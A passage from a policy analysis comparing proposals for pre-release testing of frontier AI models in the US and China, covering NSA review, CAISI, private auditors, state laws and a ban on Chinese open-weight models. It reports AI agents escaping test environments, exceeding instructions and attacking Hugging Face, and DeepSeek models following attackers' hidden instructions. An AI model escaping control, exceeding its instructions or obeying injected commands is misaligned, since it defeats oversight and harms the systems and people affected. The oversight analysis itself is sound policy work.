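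The gap explains less about the incident channel, which both leaders say they want. Two months after they announced it, the public still didn't know who would answer a call. The governments may have settled this privately, and two months isn't long in diplomacy. But if they haven't, the channel still needs staff and procedures, which each government could supply without giving up any advantage over the other.

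## What has been proposed to fill the gap, and what are the objections?

American proposals include compulsory government review of frontier models, leaving the testing to private auditors, and a bigger budget for CAISI. They differ most over who, if anyone, could stop a release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that two prominent proposals in Congress, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, do not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before release. His own plan would require that decision. The table compares the main American designs.

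| Design | Who tests | Which models | Who decides on release | Time allowed | If the reviewer is late | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | "Covered" models, under Commerce Department rules | NSA, through its recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer can release | Unclear |
| Senator Cantwell's principles | Government and outside testers | Frontier models | Undecided | Testing is continuous | Undecided | Yes |
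| Sexton's plan | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Frontier models, by training volume and capability | CAISI or the auditors | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Those of large developers | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Release doesn't wait for a review | Unclear |
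| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | Those of the largest developers | The developer, unless a judge halts the model | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Release doesn't wait for a review | Unclear |
| A stronger CAISI | CAISI | Those that developers submit, and published weights | The developer | By agreement | The developer can release | Usually after publication |
| California and New York laws | The developer | Very large models | The developer | None | No review | Yes, if the model is large enough |
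| Illinois law | An independent auditor | Frontier models | The developer | One audit a year | Release doesn't wait for an audit | Unclear |

### Compulsory government review

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. It would turn the voluntary review in Trump's June order into a duty and extend it beyond hacking. MeriTalk describes a procedure with four steps:

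1. Before it first releases a covered model, or deploys a substantially modified version, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment.
2. The NSA has 30 days to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if it needs them.
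3. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.
4. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer can deploy the model anyway.

The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies, so it would largely decide which models the Act covers and what counts as a substantial modification. The definition of a substantial modification would determine much of the NSA's workload. If five developers each submitted one new model and eleven substantial modifications a year, the NSA would have 60 reviews to do. About five would be under way at any time if each took 30 days, and about ten if each took 60. Few people in government can do this work, and the last step would let models through unreviewed when the NSA was busiest. Khan criticised OpenAI's proposal for the same reason.

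The reply is that without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months. Drug regulation gives this worry some support. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. But a missed deadline matters much less for a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw, than for published weights. A law could allow a closed model to be released once the deadline passed and make open weights wait for the evaluation result.

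Sixty days would also be too short for an uplift study like RAND's, so the NSA would have to judge biological risks mainly from written tests, with help from biologists elsewhere in government. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. That is a good argument for using classified knowledge in the review, but a weaker one for putting the NSA in charge, since the agency has its own uses for a model that can hack. Outsiders would also have trouble finding mistakes in a secret review. The usual answer is to publish the reasons for each decision and leave out details that would help an attacker.

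The risks MeriTalk lists don't include agents that escape or exceed their instructions, the problem behind most of the failures of summer 2026. Gottheimer named accountability for rogue agents among the subjects the next Congress could take up.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles that address that problem more directly, published on 7 October by Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and the standards would cover loss of control and escapes from test environments. The government and outside groups would then test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested dividing the work by expertise, with national-security agencies testing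 whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons and outside groups testing whether agents deceive their operators.

Continuous testing could catch a problem during development that a review at release would miss. But the principles aren't yet a bill, and they leave open what happens when a model fails. The aide said the penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. Cantwell's plan would provide better evidence, but it doesn't yet settle whether anyone could hold a model back.

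Sexton is clearer that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. He would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, and would put a time limit on any decision to block one. The danger is that a president could use this power to punish a company he disliked. Sexton accepts this but replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, citing Fable 5, which the Commerce Department restricted without a systematic evaluation.

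That reply works only if the new law replaces the old powers. A president who had both a licensing agency and export control could use whichever was more convenient. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared with members of Congress, would prevent this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The department would need to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

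Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design because it lost two models for 18 days after a letter from the commerce secretary. A judge would provide real protection against another such letter. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, Commerce would probably have lost in court. But the draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a drug company has to prove that its product is safe. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly, but not necessarily before every release. If they reported a danger after the developer had published a model's weights, the judge could halt the developer's own service but not the copies other people had downloaded.

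Baker Botts describes the framework on which Anthropic based the bill as covering only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. This answers the complaint that regulation favours large firms, because a startup would have no compliance costs. But a small company could publish a dangerous model without review. A threshold based on capability would cover that company, but even a month's delay for review may be harder on a startup than on OpenAI.

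Two other proposals would go further than any of these. One comes from Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat, who wants AI companies to obtain a public charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress itself would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and that companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities. Isolation would reduce the chance of another escape during a test. But the framework also puts union representatives on boards and keeps AI companies out of search, retail and banking, so a member of Congress who wanted only the testing would have to accept those provisions too.

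The other, S. 2938, is a 2025 Senate bill that would put the testing in the Energy Department, which already has classified laboratories. Under the text on Congress.wiki, no one could deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's duties to the testing programme, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. A very profitable company might pay that minimum, so the prohibition would depend on courts imposing more.

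### A stronger CAISI without a licence

A less disputed option is to keep CAISI as an adviser but make it harder to ignore or abolish. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre by law, with a deadline of 60 days after enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). The executive branch created CAISI, so a hostile commerce secretary could currently close it. A legal basis might also help CAISI recruit specialists, who would have less reason to fear losing their jobs.

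The proposed funding is more modest. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would be ten times CAISI's regular appropriation and slightly more than UK AISI receives. House spending rules limited H.R. 9363 to $20 million. Transformer quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who thinks this would let CAISI do slightly more of its current work, and do it slightly better.

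Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department altogether, because Commerce's main task is to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has secure facilities and supercomputers suited to the testing. But moving the centre could disrupt its work for months, and a new department would have its own interests. H.R. 9363 calls only for a study of moving it within Commerce.

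The objection to these changes is that a company could still ignore a bad result. Supporters can reply that UK AISI has no power over releases either, yet developers publish its findings in their system cards. CAISI could also do useful work on models with published weights, which it can test without anyone's permission. But officials stopped its public reports in June 2026 with a simple instruction. A bigger budget would not prevent that from happening again, and a statute would do so only if it required publication. A duty to publish would probably increase CAISI's influence more than any other change, and at the least cost.

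### Private auditors

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have the government license private auditors called independent verification organisations. So would the FRONTIER Act, the bill they introduced in July to enact part of that draft. Under the draft, an auditor would check whether a large developer obeyed the law and whether its safety plan was good enough to control catastrophic risks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. IAPP's *A view from DC* stresses that the audits would come after training and that no federal agency would get a veto. The draft also doesn't require developers to follow their auditors' advice.

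The FRONTIER Act also requires an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. This power could have been useful in the summer of 2026, when agents escaped from models that were still in training or testing. But an auditor would have had to notice the risk in time, and the power would belong to the same official who restricted Fable 5.

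Private auditors can pay higher salaries than governments can, and a president would find it harder to pressure several firms than one office. Their main weakness is that developers pay them, so a developer may replace a harsh auditor with a more lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 crisis could choose the agency that would give their securities the best rating. Licensing gives some protection, because an auditor that approved everything could lose its licence, but the licensing agency would need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit. CAISI would have that task under the draft, so private auditing would still require skilled government staff.

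The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to address the conflict of interest with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job, so developers could no longer choose their own. The memo favors private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court rulings have made federal agencies less independent of the president. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president might put pressure on it, although individual findings would probably be harder to influence if the clearinghouse only chose the auditor. Paying the fees would also be voluntary, and a developer that expected a bad audit would have the least reason to join.

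Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier companies give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic planned to provide desks, access badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to a similar arrangement. It is unclear how far either company has got since. The White House Accord, which both signed two weeks later, commits them to hiring an external auditor, but the auditor would visit and report to the board rather than be based at the company.

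Embedded evaluators could see things that testing a finished model can't show. An outsider who saw OpenAI's security alert of 27 June, and had no stake in finishing the hacking test, might have objected when on-call staff let it continue. But people who work daily beside a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions, and a company that admitted them voluntarily can ask them to leave. A law could guarantee their access, require them to rotate between companies and let them report to a regulator without the developer's permission.

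### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. These larger developers must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models inside the company, which addresses at least part of the problem that appeared in 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

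Illinois will go further from 2028, when its SB 315 will require annual independent audits of frontier models. It is the first state law to do so, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). A developer could still release several models between audits, and none of the three states requires an official's approval before releasing a model.

Many in the industry and in Congress object that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies. Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored the Great American AI Act draft, warned that they could put the country behind China. The draft would override state laws on the development of models for three years, but not laws on their use after deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could void several duties in the three state laws. If Congress passed such a clause in 2027, it would last into 2030, and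 Illinois's audits might not start on time.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has "repeatedly failed" to pass meaningful protections (Insurance Journal, 2026). The group has a good point about timing, because state laws already require publication and the federal review doesn't exist. But a state can't give testers the classified knowledge that some evaluations need. A federal law could set a minimum and let states require more, which would preserve the state laws but do little for companies that want one set of rules.

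### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January will expire, so Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs, though in a more favourable Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

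Trump will still be president, though, and in March his White House asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator. To pass a bill, Democrats would normally need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If he vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted for it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

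Some Republicans want more oversight. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. One Republican and two Democrats have outlined AI safety legislation, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill, which cites the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A shutdown order would work on a company's servers but not on downloaded weights.

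The Democrats' majority may also make agreement with Republicans harder. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are weaker and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. Congress therefore looks more likely to expand CAISI's role in the next two years than to create a federal power to block releases, though a serious incident could change that quickly.

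### Proposals for China

The least disruptive change for China would be to add frontier tests to the existing filing procedure, as the American analyst Matt Sheehan expects the CAC to do for hacking. The CAC could enforce the results without a new institution. But the present pass mark is an average over all risks, so the CAC would need a separate limit for each danger. It would also need specialists to do the testing and a rule that developers must file before publishing weights, which the present Measures probably don't require.

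A second possibility is to require each company to write and follow a safety policy, with thresholds at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Much of the detailed work on such policies is Chinese, in the voluntary frameworks that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and with Z.AI. If the government made policies like these compulsory, companies could tailor the tests to their own models and the CAC would have commitments to enforce. The weakness, as in California, is that developers set their own limits. To address this, officials could set minimum thresholds, building on version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which already grades risks.

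The idea of one empowered testing body comes mainly from outside China. Asia Society, an American organisation, hopes that Beijing will concentrate its testing in a few members of CnAISDA and give them more power. Several senior leaders have reasons to resist such a body because it would intrude on their portfolios. It would also answer to the party, so foreign governments might not believe its results, and Chinese users couldn't be sure whether it had blocked a model for safety or political reasons. Beijing could avoid some of the resistance by leaving the final decision with the CAC but requiring it to wait for the testers' report.

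Chinese officials haven't publicly chosen among these designs, any of which could go into the AI law or safety standards they are preparing.

### Foreign weights

Even a perfect review in one country couldn't stop a developer in the other from publishing a model's weights. Opponents of mandatory review can fairly say that it would delay American models while attackers downloaded foreign ones. The best answer is that the leading closed models were still roughly four to eight months ahead of Chinese open weights in the government tests of 2026. While that lead lasts, a review can still keep the most dangerous abilities from spreading and give defenders time to repair their software, but this argument gets weaker as the lead shrinks.

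Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. He introduced it on 1 October with the Republican Nick LaLota. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended going further, with bans in federal contract work and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security has already kept DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems.

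The bill would protect the government from some real dangers. An agency's AI agent might follow an attacker's hidden instructions, as DeepSeek's models often did in CAISI's tests, or a model might contain a flaw its developer planted deliberately. The ban on purchases would reach further than the ban on devices, because suppliers would have to find out which models their products were built on. Anysphere, for example, built the main model of its programming tool Cursor on a model from Moonshot AI. A company that wanted federal customers might drop Chinese models from its other products too, since maintaining two versions costs money.

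But the bill wouldn't stop private companies, private citizens or criminals from downloading the weights. The House investigation found Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and it concluded that their use across the American economy was hard to track. An attacker could use GLM-5.3 from his own computer to try to break into a federal network, whatever was installed on the network's machines. The ban is also based on a model's country of origin rather than its danger, so it would allow an equally capable American open-weight model.

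The ban could even hurt defenders. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Under the ban, a federal agency in the same position would need the law to make an exception for security work, or an American developer to give it a model with fewer refusals. Agencies would still need CAISI or someone else to test Chinese models as soon as they appeared, since attackers could use them against federal networks.
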